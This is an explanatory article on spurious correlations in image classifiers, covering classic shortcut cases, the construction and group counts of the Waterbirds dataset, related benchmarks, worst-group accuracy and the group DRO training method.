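# Spurious correlations in image classification: spurious attributes, group labels and the Waterbirds setting

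## How a classifier can learn the background instead of the object

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, naming what the picture shows. Most are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn pixel values into a probability for each label. Developers gather correctly labeled pictures and adjust the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels. The network can achieve this match using any part of the picture that predicts the label. If most waterbirds in the pictures float on water and most landbirds sit among trees, the network can tell them apart by the background and make hardly any use of the bird.

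A picture's *label*, written y, is its correct class, here waterbird or landbird. A *core feature* is a part of the picture that belongs to the object named by the label, such as the bill, feet or plumage. The background is a *spurious attribute*, written a, which is a property associated with the label in the training pictures that the developers do not want the classifier to rely on. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list texture and secondary objects as other examples. The association between label and attribute in a dataset is the *spurious correlation*. "Correlation" is used broadly here to mean any observed relationship between two variables, as Bell and Wang (2026) explain in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in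 *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird example into a dataset, Waterbirds, by placing birds on water and land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

### What standard training lowers

Training needs a number for how wrong an output is, and that number is the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training pictures as small as possible:

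$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is the i-th picture, y_i its label, f_θ the network and ℓ the loss. The formula has no separate term for the bird or the attribute a, so any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict y lowers the average loss, whichever part of the picture it comes from.

Suppose half the training pictures show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 95% of the pictures of each kind have the usual background. A network that always gives each label a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A network that uses only the background, and gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that usually goes with it, has an average loss of 0.20. A network that uses only the bird will sometimes be wrong, because bills are small and some birds face away. If it is right 90% of the time on any background and gives its answers a probability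 of 0.90, its average loss is 0.33, higher than that of the network that uses only the background.

A network can learn to use both cues. If their errors are independent, the best combination has an average loss of 0.12, lower than either cue achieves alone. But when the cues conflict, this combination follows the background, because the background is right more often. The combined network therefore misclassifies every bird on its unusual background, which is one picture in twenty, and classifies the rest correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, compared with 90% for the network that used only the bird.

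The example depends on the bird being harder to recognise than the scene, because a network that identified every bird perfectly would gain nothing from using the water in the background. More generally, Ye and colleagues say that standard training favours the attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn. The training data do not rule this out, because infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly and, as Bell and Wang note, developers have only limited control over which one training produces. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues describe machines "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

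Three cases from 2016 and 2018 made the problem widely known. Later papers often retell them, sometimes inaccurately, so this section describes the original experiments.

### Cows on pasture and cows on the beach

The opening figure of *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a paper about wildlife cameras, shows three photographs of cows with the five most confident labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service, gave each one. For cows on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For one picture of cows by the sea, it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For the other, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". The figure suggests that this happened because the training data contained few cows on beaches, but it does not test that explanation, since Beery and colleagues had not trained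 the system and could not vary its training pictures.

One study trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. Because the camera does not move, the background at each site hardly changes. The study used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest. It trained a network on ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures from other days at those ten and on pictures from nine new sites. With empty frames removed, the network misclassified 19% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41% of those from new ones.

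Cropping each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scene, cut the error rate to 8% at familiar sites but only to 20% at new ones. Training on all the available crops from the familiar sites, instead of a quarter of them, raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. The mix of species was similar at both kinds of site, so Beery and colleagues doubted that it explained the gap. The experiment is good evidence that such classifiers transfer badly to new places, but weaker evidence that the background alone was responsible, because the sites also differed in lighting and type of camera. Researchers still use the pictures to test transfer, and *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the African savanna to test it between regions.

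Many readers will know a different version, in which a network learns to tell cows from camels by grass and sand. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a thought experiment and cited the camera-trap paper for the underlying problem. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) described it as a network that Beery and colleagues had trained, and Bell and Wang also attribute it to the camera-trap paper, but none of these researchers trained a cow and camel classifier.

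### Huskies, wolves and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to test whether people could spot the problem if they saw explanations of its predictions. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

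Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a cue it might be using. The students next saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single picture and marks the patches that mattered most. After seeing the explanations, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

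This case shows that people with some training can look at ten of a classifier's answers, eight of them correct, and miss a cue as crude as snow. It cannot show how often classifiers learn to rely on snow by accident, since the snow was there by design. The evidence for the value of explanations is weaker because the sample was small. The same students also answered twice with no comparison group, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change.

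### Chest X-rays and the hospitals that took them

The third case is the most serious, because nobody planted the cue and the task was medical. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia and scored them by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

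The network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The gap is explained by the difference in pneumonia rates between the two training systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays carried the label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking X-rays only by their hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on one hospital system at a time, where knowing the hospital is no help, its AUC dropped to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

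They then ran a controlled test using training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the network scored 0.739 on the systems it had trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases were at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease in training thus raised the network's score on the systems it had trained on and lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.899 and 0.641.

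Zech and colleagues also trained a second network, separate from the pneumonia network, to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Heatmaps of the regions that contributed most to its output highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But the network didn't need the token, since on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Some accounts, including those of Ye and colleagues and Bell and Wang, say that the pneumonia network itself relied on the tokens, which goes beyond what the experiment found. The comparisons between hospitals support the broader claim that the pneumonia network used some kind of difference between hospitals, and removing every token from the images would probably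 not have stopped this.

### After the classic cases

Newer work on X-rays is more mixed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. The networks mostly kept their ability to rank patients. Over the findings that the sites share, the AUC of one network fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner. But the cut-offs for raising an alarm no longer worked. At Stanford the same network caught 0.8% of oedema (fluid in the lungs) cases, down from 42.4% at NIH. Heatmaps added almost nothing to the network's own confidence as a way to find individual errors. The husky study had asked people to find one planted cue that ran through ten pictures, which is easier than telling which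 single output is wrong.

General-purpose models trained on large collections of pictures and text also have this problem. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives the example of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions, identifying a water ouzel from the water around it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures. On 124 real pictures with a misleading cue, such as an umbrella under a sunny sky, none of the models beat random guessing (40.7%), although they scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. Part of that gap comes from how the pictures were selected. Yang and colleagues started from 11,225 wrong answers by one model, GPT-4o, and kept only the cases where they could show that a cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models. The scores therefore indicate that such cues can mislead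 large models, but are weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Why an ordinary test misses the fault

Developers normally test a classifier on pictures held back at random from the same collection as the training pictures, so the background predicts the label equally well in both sets. The test can therefore reveal that a network has merely memorised its training pictures, but not that it relies on the background. In the bird example above, the network that follows the background would score 95% on this test and the network that uses only the bird would score 90%, so a developer who relied on the test would choose the wrong network.

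*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three also work on test pictures with the same layout, so a perfect score doesn't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by position. A larger test set with the original layout would only have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading score.

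The reversal also happens with real data. In a text experiment from the same study, Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sort messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. One was trained on the raw messages, including headers and authors' names, and the other on a version with many such clues removed. The first was more accurate on held-out messages from the same source (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% versus 69.0%).

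Testing a classifier on pictures from a new place can reveal its reliance on a misleading association only if that association is weaker there. For example, doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so X-rays labelled with the condition often contain one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) calls the drain a typical shortcut for pneumothorax classifiers. Because doctors in other hospitals treat the condition the same way, a network that detects drains might pass a test at a new hospital and still, as Zech and colleagues warned, miss patients in an emergency department who have not yet had a drain inserted.

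## How the Waterbirds dataset was made

Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and Liang made the Waterbirds images themselves so that they could choose how often each kind of bird appeared on each kind of background. Researchers who test a classifier on X-rays from a new hospital don't have this control and must accept whatever associations they find. An appendix to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* gives the procedure for making the Waterbirds images.

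### From bird photographs to pasted pictures

The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. For each photograph, CUB records the species and a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the bird. CUB has no label for waterbird or landbird, so Sagawa and colleagues derived one from the species names. They counted two sets of birds as waterbirds:

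- seabirds: albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern
- waterfowl: gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon

Every other bird was labelled a landbird. A zoologist would move the guillemot to the first list, but birds on both lists get the same label. The label depends only on the species, so a gull photographed in a car park would still be a waterbird. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) points out that each class contains more than ten species. A network that ignores the background therefore has to find features that pelicans, puffins and mallards share and that sparrows lack.

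Next, Sagawa and colleagues used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene type. The water backgrounds came from the Places categories ocean and natural lake. The land backgrounds came from bamboo forest and broadleaf forest, so "land" in Waterbirds always means forest.

In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and the other 5% on land, while 95% of the landbirds appear on land and 5% on water. According to *ExMap* (2024), the 95% represents a distribution that could arise in real data.

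The original CUB photographs probably link birds to habitats too, since people tend to photograph gulls near water, but the strength of that link depends on where the photographers went. Pasting the birds onto new backgrounds replaces it with a link of known strength. Nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand either, because whoever pastes the bird already knows which background they used.

The masks are also useful after the pasting because they give the exact outline of every bird. Researchers can use them to check which part of a picture a network relies on, or to separate bird from background during training. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still uses Waterbirds as a test, but in its main experiments it separates bird from background with a detector trained on 287 coarser, hand-drawn masks instead. The paper also tests Qwen3-VL, a model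 that answers questions about pictures, on the Waterbirds task, with a prompt that includes the instruction "Ignore the background for your answer."

### How many pictures there are of each kind

Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs. They then moved a random 20% of the training photographs into a validation set, which developers use to choose settings such as how long to train. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the resulting counts:

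| Bird and background | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) gives the same four training counts, and the total and the smallest count match the figures that Sagawa and colleagues report. The counts also fit the recipe, since 184 of the 3,682 training landbirds and 56 of the 1,113 training waterbirds, or 5.0% of each, are on the unusual background.

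Waterbirds on land are the rarest combination because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training pictures, and only one waterbird in twenty is on land. The same share of landbirds is on water, but landbirds on water are more than three times as common as waterbirds on land.

The three sets contain 11,788 pictures in total, which is the number of photographs in CUB. Each photographed bird therefore appears only once, on either a water or a land background.

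### Balanced within each class, but not between classes

In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds instead of applying the 95% rule. (The validation set has an odd number of landbirds, so 467 are on one background and 466 on the other.) They did not make the two classes equal in size, so the test set has 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds.

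The four groups in the Waterbirds test set are not equal in size, which matters when interpreting a score. A *group* is all the pictures that share one label and one background. Landbirds make up 78% of the birds on water and 78% of the birds on land, so the background gives no information about the label. A network that used only the background would be right on half the test pictures, while one that always answered "landbird" would be right on 78%. If the four groups were equal in size, both networks would score 50%.

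Published descriptions of the Waterbirds test set are sometimes wrong. A table in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) gives the test set's ratio of usual to unusual backgrounds as 95:5, but that is the training set's ratio. The test set's ratio is 50:50.

The even split was meant to give a more precise measure of accuracy on the rare kinds of picture. With the training ratio, the test set would have contained about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. If a network classified 70% of 64 such pictures correctly, the margin of error at the 95% level would be about 11 percentage points either way, which is enough to hide most differences between two training methods. With 642 pictures, the margin would be about 3.5 points. Sagawa and colleagues note that they could do this only because they generated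 the pictures themselves. With collected photographs, they had no way to produce more of the rare kinds.

The even split has a side effect on average accuracy. Unusual backgrounds make up half of the test pictures but only 5% of the training pictures, so a plain average over the test set would not describe how the network does on data like the data it was trained on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the accuracy on each group separately and weight it by the group's share of the training set:

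$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g$$

Here n_g is the number of training pictures in group g, n is 4,795, and acc_g is the test accuracy on that group. The weights are 73.0% for landbirds on land, 3.8% for landbirds on water, 1.2% for waterbirds on land and 22.0% for waterbirds on water. A network that correctly classifies every bird with its usual background and half of the others would have a plain test accuracy of 75% but a weighted average of 97.5%. Comparing "average accuracy" across papers therefore requires knowing which of the two each paper reports.

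The validation set's even split is harder to justify as a model of real use. Developers normally hold pictures back at random, which would have left about 13 waterbirds on land in the validation set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their set differs from this. They wanted stable settings so they could compare training methods fairly, and they expected that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

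Later work has had the same advantage. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) propose a training method that doesn't need the background of each training picture to be recorded. They still use the recorded backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set to tune the method, and they found that it needs this information to work well.

### What makes a setting Waterbirds-style

Many datasets now follow the Waterbirds design. They have a short list of labels, often only two, and a known value of the spurious attribute for every picture. Their makers control how strongly the label and attribute are correlated in training, and they test on pictures where that correlation is broken. Ordinary photographs easily meet the first two conditions if somebody has annotated them. The other two usually require making the pictures or having enough of them to select a suitable set.

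CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, is often used alongside Waterbirds but meets only the first two conditions. Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a test in the same paper. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the attribute is gender, which CelebA records as male or not male. They kept the official split and didn't combine images as they had for Waterbirds, so the association between hair color and gender comes from the original photographs. In the training set, 24% of the 94,509 women are blond, compared with 2% of the 68,261 men.

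The imbalance in CelebA also differs from the one in Waterbirds, where both unusual combinations are rare. The CelebA training set has only 1,387 blond men but 71,629 women who are not blond, more than any other combination. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list these women as a minority group, because they go against the association between women and blond hair. In this literature, a "minority" group can therefore be one that goes against an association, even if it contains many images.

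The CelebA test set keeps the association between blond hair and gender. It contains 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men, which is close to the training ratio. A network that relies on gender will therefore score well on the test set as a whole, and researchers can see the problem only by scoring the blond men separately.

The other four datasets all change something about the Waterbirds recipe.

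**Waterbirds-100%** puts every training bird on its usual background, so the training set has no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, test on both this version and the original 95% version. In the original, 240 training birds appear on unusual backgrounds. They are evidence against classifying by background, and a training method can give them extra weight. The 100% version has no such birds, so bird and background predict the training labels equally well, as shape and position did in the stars and moons experiment. Any preference for the bird has to come from something other than the labels.

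*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) introduces Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with the same birds and different scenes. It uses the scripts that generated Waterbirds, but takes urban backgrounds from the Places categories for streets and downtowns, and rural ones from those for farms and cultivated fields. Each group has the same number of pictures as its counterpart in Waterbirds. If a training method does well on one dataset and badly on the other, the backgrounds are the likely cause, because group sizes can't explain the difference.

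The same paper includes a dataset called Animals vs. Plants, which keeps the group sizes but uses natural photographs from Asia and Europe instead of pasted images. The attribute is the continent, which is harder to recognise than the difference between an animal and a plant, so the attribute is no longer the easier cue.

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated whole pictures instead of pasting them together from parts. They wrote descriptions of a dog in a place, varying the dog's fur, its pose and the time of day, and gave them to Stable Diffusion, a program that produces pictures from text. Stable Diffusion sometimes left the dog out, so they used a second program to caption each picture and kept only those whose captions contained keywords such as "dog". The dataset has about 152,000 pictures of four breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) on six backgrounds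 (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow).

Spawrious has two designs, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own usual background in training, and all four breeds share one further background. The training data come in two *environments*, which are sets collected under different conditions. Each breed appears on its usual background in 97% of its pictures in one environment and 87% in the other. Lynch and colleagues intended this difference to signal that the association is unreliable, and some training methods use this kind of signal. Waterbirds doesn't provide it because it has one training set with one ratio.

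The test is also harsher than the one in Waterbirds. In the easy one-to-one version, bulldogs appear mostly in deserts during training and labradors mostly on dirt, and the test set swaps these backgrounds. It also swaps jungle and snow for dachshunds and corgis. A network that used only the background would get all of these test pictures wrong, but would get half of the Waterbirds test pictures right.

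In the many-to-many design, pairs of breeds share pairs of backgrounds. In the easy version's training set, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on dirt or in jungle, while labradors and corgis appear only on snow or beaches. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. In training, the background narrows the answer to two breeds, and the network has to use the dog itself to choose between them. Lynch and colleagues assigned the names "easy", "medium" and "hard" according to how well a classifier with standard training did, not on the basis of theory.

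Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals by selecting photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It has four labels: landbird, waterbird, small dog and big dog. Landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water, as in Waterbirds, while small dogs usually appear indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each label occurs with two backgrounds, which makes eight groups. The training set has 10,500 pictures for each label, about 10,000 on the usual background and 500 on the unusual one. The test set has 500 pictures from every group, so it is balanced both between and within classes.

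Joshi and colleagues describe the validation set as balanced, with 525 pictures per label, but 525 is odd and cannot split evenly into two groups. A split of 500 and 25 would match the training ratio, so anyone who tunes on this set should first count the pictures in each group.

SpuCo, the software package that distributes the dataset, also offers the birds alone as SpuCoBirds. This is the closest equivalent to Waterbirds without pasted images. It has the same two labels and the same kind of attribute, but the birds were photographed where they actually were. Because the images were selected from ImageNet, and researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, that network may already have been trained on the test pictures. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues started from a CLIP network when they used SpuCoAnimals, but kept the usual ImageNet network for Waterbirds and CelebA.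 Differences between their results on these datasets may therefore come partly from the starting network.

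## Groups as pairs of label and attribute

Researchers divide images into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and score a classifier by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) also uses these groups in training.

### Labels, attributes and groups

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) defines each example as a triple (x, y, a) of image, label and attribute value, and its group as the pair g = (y, a). Some papers use different terms. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls the attribute a domain and each pair a subpopulation.

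If 𝒴 is the set of labels and 𝒜 the set of attribute values, the number of groups is

$$m = |\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}|$$

Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, so m = 4. Because m is a product, it grows quickly, and the rarer groups can become very small. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of coloured handwritten digits with five labels and five colours, which makes 25 groups. Only 270 of the 54,000 training pictures have an unusual colour, and these are spread over 20 groups, or about 13 pictures each.

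In the majority groups, the label and attribute have their usual pairing. In Waterbirds, these groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, which together have 4,555 training images. The minority groups, which break that pairing, are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, with 240 training images in total.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the test accuracies acc_g on the m groups:

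$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\, \text{acc}_g$$

*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) judges classifiers by the group where they are least accurate, because nobody knows how common each group will be in use. A classifier that is at least 80% accurate on every group is also at least 80% accurate on any mixture of them, as long as the pictures within each group stay similar to those it was tested on.

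### Why label or background alone is not enough

The table below shows the results of applying three simple rules to the Waterbirds training counts. The first rule uses only the background, the second always predicts "landbird", and the third uses only the bird. As in the earlier example, the third rule is right 90% of the time on any background.

| Pictures counted | Background only | Always "landbird" | Bird only |
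|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,795 | 95.0% | 76.8% | 90% |
| Landbirds | 95.0% | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 95.0% | 0% | 90% |
| Birds on land | 98.4% | 98.4% | 90% |
| Birds on water | 85.2% | 14.8% | 90% |
| Landbirds on land | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on water | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The background rule is 95% accurate on both landbirds and waterbirds, so a developer who scored it by label alone would see no problem. Scored by background, its accuracy on water is lower, at 85.2%, but still looks respectable. The rule gets all 184 landbirds on water wrong, but scoring by label averages them with 3,498 landbirds on land, and scoring by background averages them with 1,057 waterbirds on water. A developer has to score the four pairs of label and background separately to see that the rule fails completely on two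 of them.

Scoring by label is enough to reveal the fault in the rule that always answers "landbird". This rule also has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, so a low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a classifier relies on the background. To distinguish the two faults, a developer has to look at the accuracies of all four groups, because the background rule fails on both minority groups, while the "landbird" rule fails on both groups of waterbirds.

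Defining groups as pairs also matters in training, because many training methods give some groups more weight than others. Reweighting the two labels changes the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds, but 95% of each still appear on their usual background, so the rule that predicts the label from the background stays 95% accurate. Reweighting the two backgrounds cannot push the rule's accuracy below 85.2%. But if each of the four pairs has its own weight, training can put all the weight on the minority groups, where the rule is always wrong.

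Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested this on handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity faces and online comments, though not on Waterbirds. In the X-ray task, the label was fluid around the lungs and the spurious attribute was a pacemaker. They trained classifiers with group DRO and with resampling, which draws equally from every group, and changed only the definition of the groups. They measured accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation, separately for each of the two values of a further attribute, such as the patient's sex, and took the lower figure. Averaged over the two methods, this accuracy was 77.9% with label-attribute pairs and 69.6% with groups based on the label alone or the attribute alone. Standard training reached 70.5%.

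Groups based on the further attribute didn't help either, even though standard training had produced large gaps in accuracy between the attribute's values. Alloula and colleagues had caused these gaps by making the spurious correlation stronger for one value than for the other. They conclude that a difference in accuracy between two groups is not a sufficient reason to train with those groups.

### What average accuracy measures

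Worst-group accuracy usually appears alongside average accuracy. For Waterbirds, this average is normally weighted by each group's share of the training set. On the weighted average, the background rule scores 95.0% and the rule that always answers "landbird" scores 76.8%. On a plain average over the test pictures, the "landbird" rule beats the background rule by almost 28 points.

The weighted average barely reflects accuracy on the rarest group, since a classifier that gets every waterbird on land wrong loses only 1.2 points. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports the plain average instead, because some of its experiments remove the minority groups from the training set. Weights based on training shares would then be zero for the groups those experiments study.

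### From many possible test sets to one worst group

Standard training fits a network to the mix of groups in the training set. Distributionally robust optimisation instead seeks the parameters that minimise the highest expected loss over a set of possible test distributions. The result depends on which distributions are in the set. If the set is too broad, training accounts for test data that would never occur, and the network performs worse on realistic data.

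In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues limit the set to mixtures of the known groups. A mixture gives each group g a share q_g of the test data. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a network with parameters θ, then the loss on the mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot be greater than its largest term:

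$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal when the whole mixture consists of the group with the highest loss. The worst possible mixture is therefore a single group, and there is no need to search through the infinitely many others. Group DRO looks for the parameters that make the highest group loss as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \max_{g}\, L_g(\theta)$$

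In the earlier example with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, this changes the choice of network. The table gives the losses of the three networks.

| Cues the network uses | Average loss, 95% usual backgrounds | Average loss, 50% usual backgrounds | Loss on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and bird | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.54 |
| Background only | 0.20 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| Bird only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

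Standard training selects the network with the lowest loss in the first column, which uses both cues. Group DRO selects the network with the lowest loss in the last column, which uses only the bird, even though that network has the highest average loss on the training mix. This result comes only from how the developer defined the groups, since the group DRO objective has no term that refers to the bird or penalizes use of the background.

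The objective covers changes in how common the groups are, but not changes within a group. If the waterbirds on land in the test set were different species from those in training, no mixture of the training groups would match the test data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests a moderate shift of this kind in the minority group of Waterbirds and finds that most existing methods lose notable worst-group accuracy.

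### How group DRO trains a network

Finding the worst group from scratch after every small change to the network would be slow, since it would mean computing the loss on the whole training set each time. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues instead keep a running weight q_g for each group and update it together with the network. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a group at random, then draw a training picture from it and compute the network's loss ℓ on that picture.
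2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small positive number that sets how fast the weights change. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the picture, by an amount proportional to the group's weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output for picture x, η_θ sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇_θ ℓ is the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction of fastest increase. In practice the algorithm processes a batch of pictures at each step.

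Suppose the network uses only the background, with a loss of 0.05 on each majority group and 3.00 on each minority group. The four weights start equal, and η_q is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, then after ten draws from each group the two minority groups would hold 95% of the weight, although they make up only 5% of the training pictures. In real training, as the weight on the minority groups grows, the updates favour features that work on unusual backgrounds, and the loss on those groups falls. If another group then has the highest loss, its weight starts to rise.

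An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, and Sagawa, Koh and colleagues found that it was sometimes unstable. Their gradual version takes less than 5% longer than standard training. They prove that it approaches the best solution at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, but only for convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the proof does not cover the networks in their experiments.

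The algorithm needs the group of every training picture, because steps 2 and 3 use the group's weight. But the network receives only the pixels, so it can classify a new picture without anyone recording the background. Researchers still need the groups of the test pictures to compute worst-group accuracy. In datasets other than Waterbirds, group labels may be missing or wrong.

Group DRO also needs training pictures from the minority groups, since it can't raise the weight of a group that has none. The background-swapping paper reports results for networks trained with and without these groups. With them, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 74.9% for standard training. Without them, it fell to 27.6%, below the 33.4% of standard training.

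### The 2019 results

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues compared standard training (ERM) with group DRO, starting from a pretrained ResNet50, an image network with 50 layers. The table shows their test results on Waterbirds, using the weighted average. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
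| 300 epochs, usual penalty | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One epoch | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Strong penalty and group adjustment | – | 93.7% | – | 90.5% |
| Best settings from a search | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |

With the usual settings, standard training reached an average accuracy of 97.3% but misclassified 40% of the worst group. The average stayed high because the minority groups have so little weight in it. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, its errors lowered the average by less than half a percentage point.

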